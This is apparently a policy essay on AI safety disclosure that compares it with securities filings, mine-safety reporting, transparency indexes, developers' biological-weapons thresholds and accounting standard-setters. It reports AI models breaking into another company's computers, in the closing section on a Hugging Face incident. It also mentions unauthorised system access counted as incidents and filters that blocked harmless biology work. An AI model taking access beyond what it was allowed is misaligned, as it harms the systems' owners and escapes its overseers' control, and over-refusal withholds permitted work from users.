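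Anthropic's directors could approve the $40 billion anyway. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over a failure to strike that balance, so someone harmed by a Claude model couldn't. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must own at least 2% of the shares or about $2 million worth, whichever is less.

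One reply is that many large shareholders do bear the wider harm, because they own shares in nearly every listed company. Madison Condon, a law professor, made this argument about climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020). A large index fund that holds both oil companies and businesses that a warmer climate would damage has a financial reason to want lower emissions. Similarly, if a pension fund owned 1% of the imaginary AI firm and 1% of every other listed company, and $4 trillion of the $10 trillion in harm fell on those other companies, its expected loss would be $150 million on the AI firm and $400 million on the rest. It would have far more reason to worry than an investor who owned only the AI firm.

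But selling its AI shares would save the fund only the $150 million. It would still face the $400 million loss, so its concern about that loss doesn't affect the share price. To act on that concern, it would have to use its votes, which are outnumbered at Anthropic. The fund also owns chipmakers, cloud companies and businesses that use AI, and these gain from faster progress, so it might well push for speed. And in the example, $6 trillion of the harm falls outside listed companies, some of it on people who own no shares.

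### Equal access and secrecy

Securities law is based on the principle that if one investor gets important information, every investor should get it. Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000 after complaints that companies were tipping off favoured analysts, bars a listed company from giving material information to market professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, unless it tells everyone at the same time. If a manager accidentally discloses such information, the company has to publish it promptly, generally within a day.

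Suppose Anthropic decides to delay a model because it failed an alignment test. Under the rule against selective disclosure, it could not tell a fund manager without also telling the public. It could tell California's Office of Emergency Services, since the rule doesn't cover government officials, or an outside tester who had agreed to keep the news secret. The rule exists because the fund manager could sell shares to somebody who doesn't know. An official who learns of a dangerous model before the public does hasn't profited at anyone's expense, and would break other laws by trading on the information. So the main argument for equal access in securities markets mostly doesn't apply to AI safety.

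Some AI safety information is dangerous to publish, which gives AI law a reason for unequal access that securities law rarely has. If a model can correct a failed step in growing a virus, officials should know that, but the transcript could help a terrorist. California lets developers redact what they publish to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or their own trade secrets. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

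Protecting trade secrets is different from the other reasons for withholding information. A listed company can sometimes black out the commercial terms of a contract it files, but it can't omit its revenue to keep it from rivals. An AI developer that withholds a test result because rivals would find it useful can give the public a less accurate picture of the danger without making anyone safer.

Securities regulators have dealt with a smaller version of this conflict between disclosure and security. Since 2023, a listed company has had to report a material cyberattack on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company can leave out technical details that would hamper its response, and the US Attorney General can allow a delay if publication would threaten national security or public safety. The public learns that the attack happened and roughly how bad it was,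 but not how to repeat it. AI safety reports could follow much the same approach. Instructions that would help an attacker may have to stay secret for as long as the danger lasts, so that part of the gap may be permanent. Lawmakers could now require more test results, incident counts and accounts of what officials did about them, since most of these would give an attacker little help.

Secrecy also means that people outside a state office would have no way to find out if it received a worrying summary every three months and did nothing. Investors who ignore a problem at least find out eventually, because the share price falls.

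### Should AI risks go into investor filings?

Several groups want to use the SEC's existing system for AI. Strauss and O'Reilly's idea that disclosure should start from the measurements developers already take for their own use fits a regulator that already collects figures on a schedule. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, has also drafted guidance on using investor disclosure. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which advises the agency but can't bind it, recommended that companies explain what they mean by AI and how their boards oversee it, and report any material effects on their operations and customers. These recommendations suit a bank that uses AI to approve loans better than a company whose main product might help someone attack a power grid.

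The best argument for this route is its force. Liability for a false prospectus is much stricter than liability under California's AI law, which has an exception for good faith. Listed companies also have to report every quarter. Congress has already required mine safety records in reports to investors, and there is some evidence that mine operators behaved differently afterwards. Anthropic's amendment of 2 November shows that the process can reveal information about a developer's safety policy within days.

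The SEC requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so a company has to report, at most, the harm that might affect its shareholders. At a company as large as Google, even a serious incident with a model might not be material. The SEC also doesn't vouch for what companies write, as the cover of every prospectus has to state, and its staff know far more about revenue than about misaligned models. Attempts to extend its rules can also fail. In 2024 the SEC adopted climate disclosure rules and defended them as useful to investors. Opponents sued, the SEC put the rules on hold, and in March 2025 it stopped defending them in court.

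Ann Lipton, a law professor, argued in *Not Everything Is About Investors* (2020) that the public has come to depend on securities filings for information about big companies, even though lawmakers designed the filings for investors. Campaigners who want information about pollution or working conditions have to pretend that it is about share prices, and they learn nothing about a company that stays private, however much harm it can do. Lipton proposed separate disclosure rules to benefit the wider public, which would apply to large companies whether or not they sell shares on a stock market. The state AI laws are closer to this proposal than to the SEC's system, since they apply according to computing power and revenue. They can therefore cover OpenAI before it lists, which it doesn't plan to do until 2027.

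Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, makes a similar case about this prospectus in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*. He thinks it covers the harms that might become a cost to Anthropic and leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. He wants the company to also file a "Public Risk Statement" covering, for example, who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. He points out that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions deskilling, the loss of skills among people who depend on AI. He and the charity Oxfam have built a register of 103 AI risks, which includes a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people.

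Much of this concerns everyday harms that fall well below the state laws' threshold for a catastrophe, so the statement would fill a gap. But many entries in the register are about other organisations' systems, and there is no agreed way for Anthropic to work out which harms its own products caused. Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report at least every two years on how they have served the people they affect, though the report goes to shareholders. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures on this describe effort rather than results. Without agreed measures, a company could write a public risk statement the way it writes its risk factors, mentioning every danger and committing to very little.

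## Mine safety records in annual reports: does it matter who reads a disclosure?

It is too early to tell whether Anthropic will handle its models more carefully now that fund managers have read about the models' risks. American mining offers a better test. In 2010 Congress made some mine owners report safety problems to investors even though a government website already listed them, so the law brought the same facts to new readers.

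Twenty-nine miners died in April 2010 when West Virginia's Upper Big Branch coal mine exploded. Inspectors had cited the mine for safety violations more than 600 times in the previous 18 months, according to State of the Planet, Columbia University's climate news site. A West Virginia senator then added a mine safety provision to the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law Congress was drafting.

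The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) sets out the rules under that provision. A company that runs a mine, or whose subsidiary does, must list its safety violations and citations in its regular reports, along with related penalties, legal cases and deaths. It must also file a Form 8-K when it receives certain serious notices from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), such as an imminent danger order, which clears miners out of the dangerous part of a mine.

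### Same facts, new readers

MSHA inspects every mine under the same safety law, but the new rule applied only to owners that file reports with the SEC. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, could therefore use the other mines as a comparison. If injuries at those mines fell by 5% because inspectors became stricter after the disaster, the study would attribute to the rule only the decline beyond 5% at the affected mines.

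The affected mines belonged to 151 SEC-registered owners, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. The researchers counted citations per hour of inspection, so a mine would not look more dangerous just because inspectors spent longer there. Compared with other mines, the affected mines had about 11% fewer citations and 13% fewer injuries, while their labour productivity fell by 0.9% (Chicago Booth, *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*). These changes happened over roughly the first three years of the law, according to *Why Less Regulation Isn't Necessarily Better* in the university's magazine.

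Injury counts and citations have different weaknesses as measures. An embarrassed owner might stop reporting minor injuries but can't stop an inspector from writing a citation. Inspectors might go easier on big companies, which would lower the citation count without preventing injuries. The lost productivity also suggests that the mines changed how they worked, since tidier paperwork alone would not have slowed them down much.

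Christensen and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that investors became more aware of safety. When a company reported an imminent danger order on Form 8-K, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on MSHA's website. The typical fall in the share price was also 1.4 percentage points larger. Funds that specialise in socially responsible investing reacted especially strongly. These investors could already look up the orders on MSHA's website, but many may not have known the data existed, whereas they routinely read SEC filings.

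Olsen (2020), in *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, looked for a similar reaction among coal companies and mostly didn't find one. Share prices did not respond to the incidents in companies' periodic reports or to most accidents that killed one miner, and there was only limited evidence that they responded when several died. The two results may be compatible, because the price falls that Christensen and colleagues measured followed urgent filings about single events. Investors may notice those filings and skip the table of citations in the quarterly report.

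Mines could also have become safer even if no outsider read the disclosures. To file the report, a company has to collect the citations from every mine each quarter and show them to the executives who certify it. Executives who had never looked at the citations might then act on them. The share-price evidence doesn't rule out this explanation, which would make investors less important to the result.

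In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry found that safety in American coal mines got much worse under listed owners, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. They found signs that shareholders know too little about what managers are doing, and that private owners have closer ties to the communities around their mines. So the Dodd-Frank rule may have partly offset a harm that comes with being listed.

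Christensen himself has doubts about the method. In *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), he accepted that such rules change what companies do, but warned that the more dangerous mines may pass to owners that don't report to the SEC. He also thought the SEC was poorly equipped for the new readers these rules attract. When it asked for comments in 2017 on another Dodd-Frank rule, about minerals that finance war in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo, individuals, charities, student and religious groups and think tanks wrote 80% of the letters. Many of these writers argued against the war and said little about the rule.

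### When investors learned something new

The safety records that mine owners gave investors were already public elsewhere. Congress came closer to the original purpose of securities law in 1964, when it gave investors facts that many companies had never published. Until then, the reporting duties of the 1934 Act had covered companies listed on an exchange. The 1964 amendments extended them to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers. The newly covered companies had to publish audited accounts, inform shareholders before meetings and reveal how many shares insiders held and traded.

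Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, compared these companies with ones whose duties had not changed, including all those on the New York Stock Exchange. They measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's gain that general market movements and a few other common factors don't explain. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that the most affected companies had an abnormal return of between 11.5% and 22.1% from the first proposal until the law took effect. Around the weeks when companies announced that they had begun to comply, it was about 3.5%.

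Greenstone and colleagues concluded that these benefits far outweighed the cost of compliance. But they could not tell how much of the gain was new value and how much was a transfer from insiders, who could no longer take as much for themselves. They interpreted the results as evidence that disclosure made managers focus more narrowly on shareholder value. That is good for investors but an awkward precedent for AI safety, because shareholders would bear only a small part of the harm from an AI catastrophe. A manager who served them more faithfully might well release a risky model sooner.

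### Ten points up, thirty points down

AI developers have had a different kind of reader since 2023, when academics at Stanford, Princeton and other universities began publishing the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index gives each developer a score out of 100, but nobody can fine a company over it. It covers foundation models, a broader category than the frontier models in the state laws.

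*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, published in December 2025, gives a developer one point for each of 100 disclosures. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as its training data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 concern what happens after release. Two researchers scored every point separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised the average score by almost ten points. A developer gets the point for publishing the results of a risk test whether they are reassuring or alarming, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe.

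Six companies have had a score in all three editions:

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of every company scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The averages exaggerate both the rise and the fall. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports, so a company could earn points by publishing something for the first time. In 2025 they made the test harder: only nine of the 100 points were unchanged, and 55 were new. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and companies that write their own reports tend to score about twice as high as the rest.

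Some companies clearly did withdraw information, though. OpenAI named its cloud provider in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped saying how much text it trained its model on. Meta described which behaviours it restricted in Llama 2 but published no technical report for Llama 4. Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 points.

Public scoring alone did not keep disclosure up among the biggest developers, but it did have some effect. Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some companies to explain for the first time how they protect their models from theft, and eight of the 13 now do. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, and the score of Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attributes the spread in scores mainly to how much each company cares about transparency, because the whole industry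 faces much the same incentives.

The scores also fit the idea that who reads a disclosure matters. The four developers that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, and the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risk, so it asks questions that a person using a chatbot wouldn't. This evidence is only suggestive because there are so few companies, and Amazon, one of the four, scored 39. Developers also seem to publish what helps them sell. Twelve of the 13 disclosed tests of their model's capabilities, but only four tested its risks before release and published the results with the model.

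These scores date from before California's law applied, when disclosure was almost entirely voluntary.

### What carries over to AI

The mine study gives some reason to think that moving a public record to a place where powerful people will see it can change behaviour at little cost. Under California's law, safety reports sit on developers' own websites, much as mine citations sat on MSHA's. Lawmakers could soon require listed developers to repeat a few safety figures in their annual reports. Analysts who never open a system card would then come across them, and so would the company's own directors.

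But the mine filings contained much better information than AI developers could supply today. MSHA inspectors had written the citations, and the SEC only made companies copy them into their reports. No official inspectorate regularly visits frontier developers and records violations, so an annual report would mostly repeat what the developer had decided to say about itself. A citation per hour of inspection also means roughly the same thing at two different mines, whereas AI developers choose their own tests, which makes their results harder to compare. Both gaps could narrow with time and money, and the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are a start.

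A harder problem is that the harm is rare. American mines have thousands of injuries a year, so a 13% drop in injuries shows up within a few years. If the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe fell by the same proportion, from 1% to 0.87%, the average wait for one would grow from 100 years to about 115. Nobody could see that difference in the record, so neither the market nor a researcher could reward a developer for it.

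Regulators could instead count smaller events, such as each time a model gains access to a system without permission, and compare the count with how much work the models did. Mine regulators already do something similar, since most citations concern hazards that haven't hurt anyone yet. Upper Big Branch received hundreds of citations before it exploded, but many mines receive them and never explode. We don't know how well small AI incidents predict large ones. A developer that knew investors were watching the count would have a reason to define an incident narrowly, which is a good reason to have someone else do the counting.

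Investor filings would also have missed much of the industry. When California passed SB 53, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not publicly traded, though Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index were unlisted. They averaged 37 points and the five listed companies averaged 46, but the listed average falls to 34 without IBM. Having public shareholders did not make companies noticeably more open about their models, and SEC rules didn't require them to be.

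Anthropic now has such shareholders too, and SpaceX, which has taken over xAI, has published a prospectus. OpenAI is still private. A private company can also come under SEC reporting rules if it has enough shareholders. The 1964 amendments set the threshold at 500 shareholders and $1 million in assets. Since 2012 the shareholder threshold has been 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who don't count as wealthy or professional investors, and the count mostly leaves out employees' shares. In *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, dornamoini argues that the test should also consider measures such as revenue or valuation, because a company can serve a billion users and stay below the threshold. That change would make a private developer report on its accounts, contracts and governance, but not its safety record unless Congress wrote a separate provision, as it did for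 mines.

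## Biological-weapons thresholds: reporting without a common standard-setter

Each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its safety framework, so comparing two developers' safety reports first requires comparing their frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists twelve developers that have them. The comparison dates from when Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2, and that policy has since reached version 3.4.

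The leading developers all try to report the point at which a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Each company wrote its own standard, though the wording is similar enough to look like a shared one.

### How three developers define the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all start from "uplift", meaning how much more someone could do with the model than without it. The definitions below come from these documents.

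| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Lower threshold | "CB-1": significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage | "High": gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat | "Tracked": helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm |
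| Higher threshold | "CB-2": replaces a rare world-class expert, so that a well-funded team could design and release a new agent as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | "Critical": lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or completes the production of an agent without human help | "Critical": helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Baseline | For CB-2, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | For High, the tools of 2021 | A world without generative AI |
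| After the lower threshold | Filters on dangerous requests, vetted access for exceptions, security controls | Safeguards before release, and security controls | Safeguards and a risk assessment before release |
| After the higher threshold | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers | No further development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | Also a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) |

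Google DeepMind distinguishes its two levels by how much harm might follow, while Anthropic and OpenAI distinguish theirs mainly by who gets the help and whether the weapon is new. Google DeepMind's levels also cover nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI still treats as a research topic.

The companies give themselves wide discretion in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will determine this. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds, based on test results and expert opinion, that should give warning before a model reaches the critical level. But it accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest update, criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgment, with little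 accountability to outsiders. At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject the advice.

The consequences also vary. OpenAI's halt at Critical lasts only until the company has specified safeguards it considers adequate, although it sounds like the toughest response. In November 2026 OpenAI released two models that it rates Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), so it had presumably specified such safeguards for cybersecurity. Anthropic commits to its own protections whatever its competitors do, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out. Google DeepMind, however, can conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if another company already offers an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. In securities disclosure, a company must report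 the same loss even if a rival lost more.

### Three models below a threshold

In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said it held this view "with some uncertainty". Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about the earlier Mythos 5, but called it much less clear than for previous models and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, as High for biology and chemistry, below Critical. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind judged the model to be below the company's critical level, the only level it then had for these weapons.

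All three models were therefore "below the threshold" at release, but the thresholds concern different capabilities. Mythos 5.1 falls short of replacing one of a few hundred top specialists. Gemini 3 Pro fell short of giving dangerous help to people of fairly modest means, which is close to the line that Anthropic and OpenAI think their models have crossed. Gemini 3 Pro may well be the least dangerous of the three, given its age, but the three reports don't establish that.

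The choice of baseline alone can change how much a model appears to raise the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a well-funded team has a 1% chance of making a new pathogen without generative AI, a 3% chance with the best models of 2023, and a 6% chance with a new model. The new model multiplies the team's chance by six against Google DeepMind's baseline of no generative AI, but only doubles it against Anthropic's baseline of 2023 models.

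Google DeepMind also has to convert the help a model gives into expected harm, which means guessing how often people will attempt an attack. Suppose a model adds five percentage points to a small group's chance of success, and a successful attack would kill a million people. The model then adds 50,000 expected deaths per attempt. If one group tries every hundred years, that is 500 expected deaths a year, and if one tries every ten years, it is 5,000. Laboratory tests can't settle which guess is right. Google DeepMind describes such estimates as highly uncertain because there is little historical data.

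The evidence differs too. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, pointed out that Anthropic's CB-2 judgment depends heavily on tests that people have to run, and asked for third-party evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for High and Critical, along with more exploratory ones. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics, and another, by an outside company, in which the model works through a simulated laboratory task with three harmless organisms.

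Even "above the threshold" can mean different things. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice. A rating also doesn't determine how strict the safeguards will be. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's filters because they were stopping too much harmless work. The filters then blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, though they still blocked areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, and Anthropic continued to treat both as CB-1. Anthropic also introduces some protections before a model reaches CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels between the existing thresholds, to give companies some guidance for decisions they already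 make.

A company's reports may not even be comparable with its own earlier ones. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and on 26 May it revised the novel-weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The change may have been an improvement, but no law requires a developer to reassess its older models under the new threshold, whereas companies usually have to restate the previous year's figures when accounting standards change. OpenAI now has two sets of thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, sets separate risk tiers for these weapons and warns that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

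### What IFRS does with an uncertain event

Accountants also have to decide when something uncertain is serious enough to report. Suppose a customer sues a company for €100 million. Under IAS 37, the international standard on provisions, the company must deduct the €100 million from its profit now if three conditions hold: it has an obligation because of something it has already done, it will probably have to pay, and it can estimate the amount reliably. The IASB defines "probable" as more likely than not. If the company's lawyers put the chance of losing at 60%, the company records a loss of €100 million. If they put it at 40%, the company records no loss but describes the lawsuit in the notes to its accounts, unless the chance of paying is remote.

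"Probable" is a higher bar in American accounting than under IFRS. Under US GAAP it means likely to occur, which many accountants take to be around 70% or more. A lawsuit that a company has a 60% chance of losing could therefore reduce its profit under IFRS but appear only in the notes under US GAAP. But both definitions are public, and each applies to every company using that standard, so an analyst can allow for the difference.

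The accounting standard doesn't ensure that companies estimate their odds of losing a lawsuit accurately. A manager who wants to protect this year's profit can find a lawyer who puts the chance of losing at 45%, and companies often reveal little about a lawsuit until they lose it. But the manager can't change the 50% threshold, whereas each AI developer both estimates its biological-weapons risk and sets the threshold for it.

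### How accountants got their standard-setters

The securities laws gave the SEC power over accounting rules, but in 1938 it decided to rely mostly on the accounting profession. It said it would presume accounts misleading unless they followed principles with "substantial authoritative support". For the next 35 years, committees of accountants supplied those principles. The members worked part-time and kept their jobs at audit firms and companies.

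This arrangement failed in 1962. The Accounting Principles Board, then the standard-setting committee, told companies to spread the benefit of a new tax credit over several years instead of counting it all at once. Some of the largest audit firms refused to enforce the rule. The SEC then said it would accept either method, and the board gave in.

The FASB replaced the board in 1973, 39 years after the Exchange Act. The trustees of a separate foundation appoint its members, who work full-time and must cut ties with former employers. They publish each proposal, collect comments, debate in public and vote. The SEC recognised the FASB's standards as authoritative that December and kept the power to overrule them.

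Independent funding took longer to establish. The FASB depended partly on contributions from companies and audit firms until 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced a compulsory fee on listed companies. The IASB had the same problem in its early years. Its trustees asked Enron for money in 2001, and in an email that a Senate inquiry released the next year, Enron's auditor wrote that the company's chief accountant had wondered whether a donation would bring access to the trustees.

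The IASB dates from 2001. Its predecessor, a committee that accountancy bodies from several countries had set up in 1973, often allowed two or more ways to account for the same item. The IASB has a paid expert board and a public consultation process much like the FASB's. It has no power over any company, so it depends on governments and regulators to adopt its standards. The EU decided in 2002 that listed companies would use IFRS from 2005, and the SEC accepted IFRS accounts from foreign companies in 2007. More than 140 countries and territories now require IFRS for most listed companies.

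Both boards have given in to outside pressure. In 1993 the FASB proposed that companies count staff share options as a cost. Technology companies objected, senators passed a resolution against the idea, and the FASB settled for disclosure in the notes until 2004. In October 2008, European politicians pressed the IASB to let banks reclassify some falling assets so the losses wouldn't show. The board changed the rule within days, without its usual consultation. Deutsche Bank used the change to keep more than €800 million of losses out of a single quarter's profit. A standard-setter with full-time members, due process and official recognition can still give in to a powerful industry or a frightened government.

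### Candidates for AI

Anthropic concedes in its policy that one company's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their models are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Several bodies could do part of that work.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a recognised standard. The European Commission has endorsed it, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. It requires every signatory to assess the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and calls for each to set measurable risk tiers. But each company decides what its tiers are, so companies can satisfy the same Code with different thresholds. The drafting experts' work ended when they delivered the text. The AI Office can interpret and update the Code, but Europe has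 no standing board to do for it what the IASB does for IFRS.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC could in principle set a common standard, because the AI Act lets developers rely on the Code only until a formal European standard replaces it. So far the Commission has mainly asked them for standards on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. They missed their original April 2025 deadline for those, which suggests that a standard for biological-weapons thresholds, a harder subject, could also be late.

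Independent certifiers already check companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, and Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. But ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, much like ISO's standards for quality control. Certifiers check whether a company has a process for identifying and handling AI risks. They don't judge how much help with a virus is too much, so two certified developers could set very different biological thresholds.

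The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models and can draw on government scientists who know what stops people from making weapons. OpenAI already plans to consult the US government on nuclear and radiological risks, where much of the relevant knowledge is classified. But CAISI can't write rules that developers must follow, and its leaders answer to whichever administration is in office.

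The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has the most direct access to information about how companies run their tests, and has published guidance on biological evaluations. Its members could probably agree on common definitions faster than anyone else. But they fund the group and could ignore its definitions. American accounting was in roughly the same position in 1962, when the profession funded its own standard-setter and firms could ignore its rules.

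One outside tester applying the same tests to every company's models would also help, even without a formal standard. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier OpenAI models and no distinct jump in biological capability. It also reports that an early version, with the separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, and that OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. If SecureBio ran the same tests on Claude and Gemini under the same conditions, readers could compare the models in a way the companies' own ratings don't allow. At present, each developer decides which outside testers get access to its models.

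### A self-regulator like FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI oversight body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Congress has not created such a body, and none of the three state laws would require developers to join one.

FINRA is a private organisation that nearly every firm selling securities to the American public must join. It writes rules for its member firms, examines the firms, and can fine or expel them. Members' fees fund it. The SEC must approve most of its rules and can overturn its punishments. An AI equivalent could write standards, send inspectors and punish violations. In accounting, the FASB, the PCAOB and the SEC share this work.

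An industry-funded body could hire people who understand frontier models at salaries a government agency can't match, and it could change its rules faster than a legislature could. Compulsory membership would also fix the main weakness of the Frontier Model Forum, since a company that disliked a threshold couldn't leave.

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and no single one can dominate it. A body for frontier developers would have only a handful of members, and everybody would know which of them a proposed biological threshold would hurt. Three or four companies would pay most of the fees and employ most of the people qualified to run the tests. Even FINRA missed the fraud of Bernard Madoff, who had held senior positions at its predecessor. Its examiners visited his brokerage regularly but didn't detect the fraud, partly because he ran it through an advisory business they didn't oversee.

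An AI version of FINRA would need a strong public agency to oversee it. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision, because a private body shouldn't make the final decision about who may do business. Congress set up the self-regulatory system for brokers in 1938, four years after it created the SEC, so the SEC was there to oversee it from the start. American AI developers have no equivalent federal regulator, so copying FINRA would mean creating both the regulator and the private body.

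### The ISSB's short cut

Standard-setting can take years rather than decades. The foundation that oversees the IASB announced a sister board, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), in November 2021. The ISSB published its first two standards, one on general sustainability risks and one on climate, in June 2023, and the international association of securities regulators endorsed them a month later. By mid-2025 more than 30 countries and territories had adopted the standards or were moving towards adopting them.

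The ISSB moved so fast partly because others had already done much of the work. It absorbed two organisations that had been writing voluntary standards for years, and built its climate standard on recommendations from 2017 that many large companies already followed. Companies had been measuring their greenhouse gases with a common method since 2001. The ISSB also relied on the IASB's foundation, consultation procedures and contacts with regulators. Its success is patchy, because the EU wrote its own sustainability standards and the United States has adopted neither set.

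AI safety reporting has some of this groundwork. The three developers' frameworks share a basic structure, and the European Code already has official backing. However, AI safety reporting has no counterpart to the common method for measuring greenhouse gases. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in every country, but there is no standard unit for how much a model helps someone work with a pathogen. In July 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta et al., 2026) was still proposing how to judge when a model has passed a threshold for such help.

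### Fixing the wrong test

Some people object that standards written now would lock in bad tests, as happened with European cars. From the 1990s, regulators measured a new car's emissions on a gentle laboratory cycle, and carmakers learned to do well on it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that in 2001 new cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory, and by 2015 about 42% more. The EU began replacing the test only in 2017.

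AI tests go out of date much faster than securities disclosure rules. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, named specific tasks for testing how well a model could work on its own. Within about a year Anthropic had replaced them with tasks it considered better, and it had to report that the change might have broken the letter of the policy. It also reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that the delay had made the tests better. If a regulator had written the original tasks and dates into law, Anthropic would have had to either run worse tests or violate it.

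A standard-setter could avoid much of this by fixing the definitions and leaving the tests open, as the IASB does when it defines "probable" without telling lawyers how to estimate the odds. It could specify whom the model is helping, what they would have had without it and how much harm counts. Each developer would then choose its own tests, but would have to publish how many people took part and what result would have changed its conclusion. This needs no new science, because the companies already make these choices separately. They have had their policies for only about three years, so this part of the gap seems to exist because the practice is new.

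Agreeing on the tests themselves will be harder, and time may not fully solve that problem. The IASB publishes its proposals and the letters it receives about them, so anyone can point out a mistake. A board for AI couldn't publish its most sensitive biological questions without helping attackers. It would have to restrict them to a small group of vetted experts, and everyone else would have to trust that group's judgment.

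## The Hugging Face break-in: what had to be reported and who could punish it

Safety frameworks mostly concern what models might help people do in the future. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers, and officials had to work out what the law required after such an incident. California's AI safety law had been in force for six months, but it did not require OpenAI to tell the state.

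### The break-in

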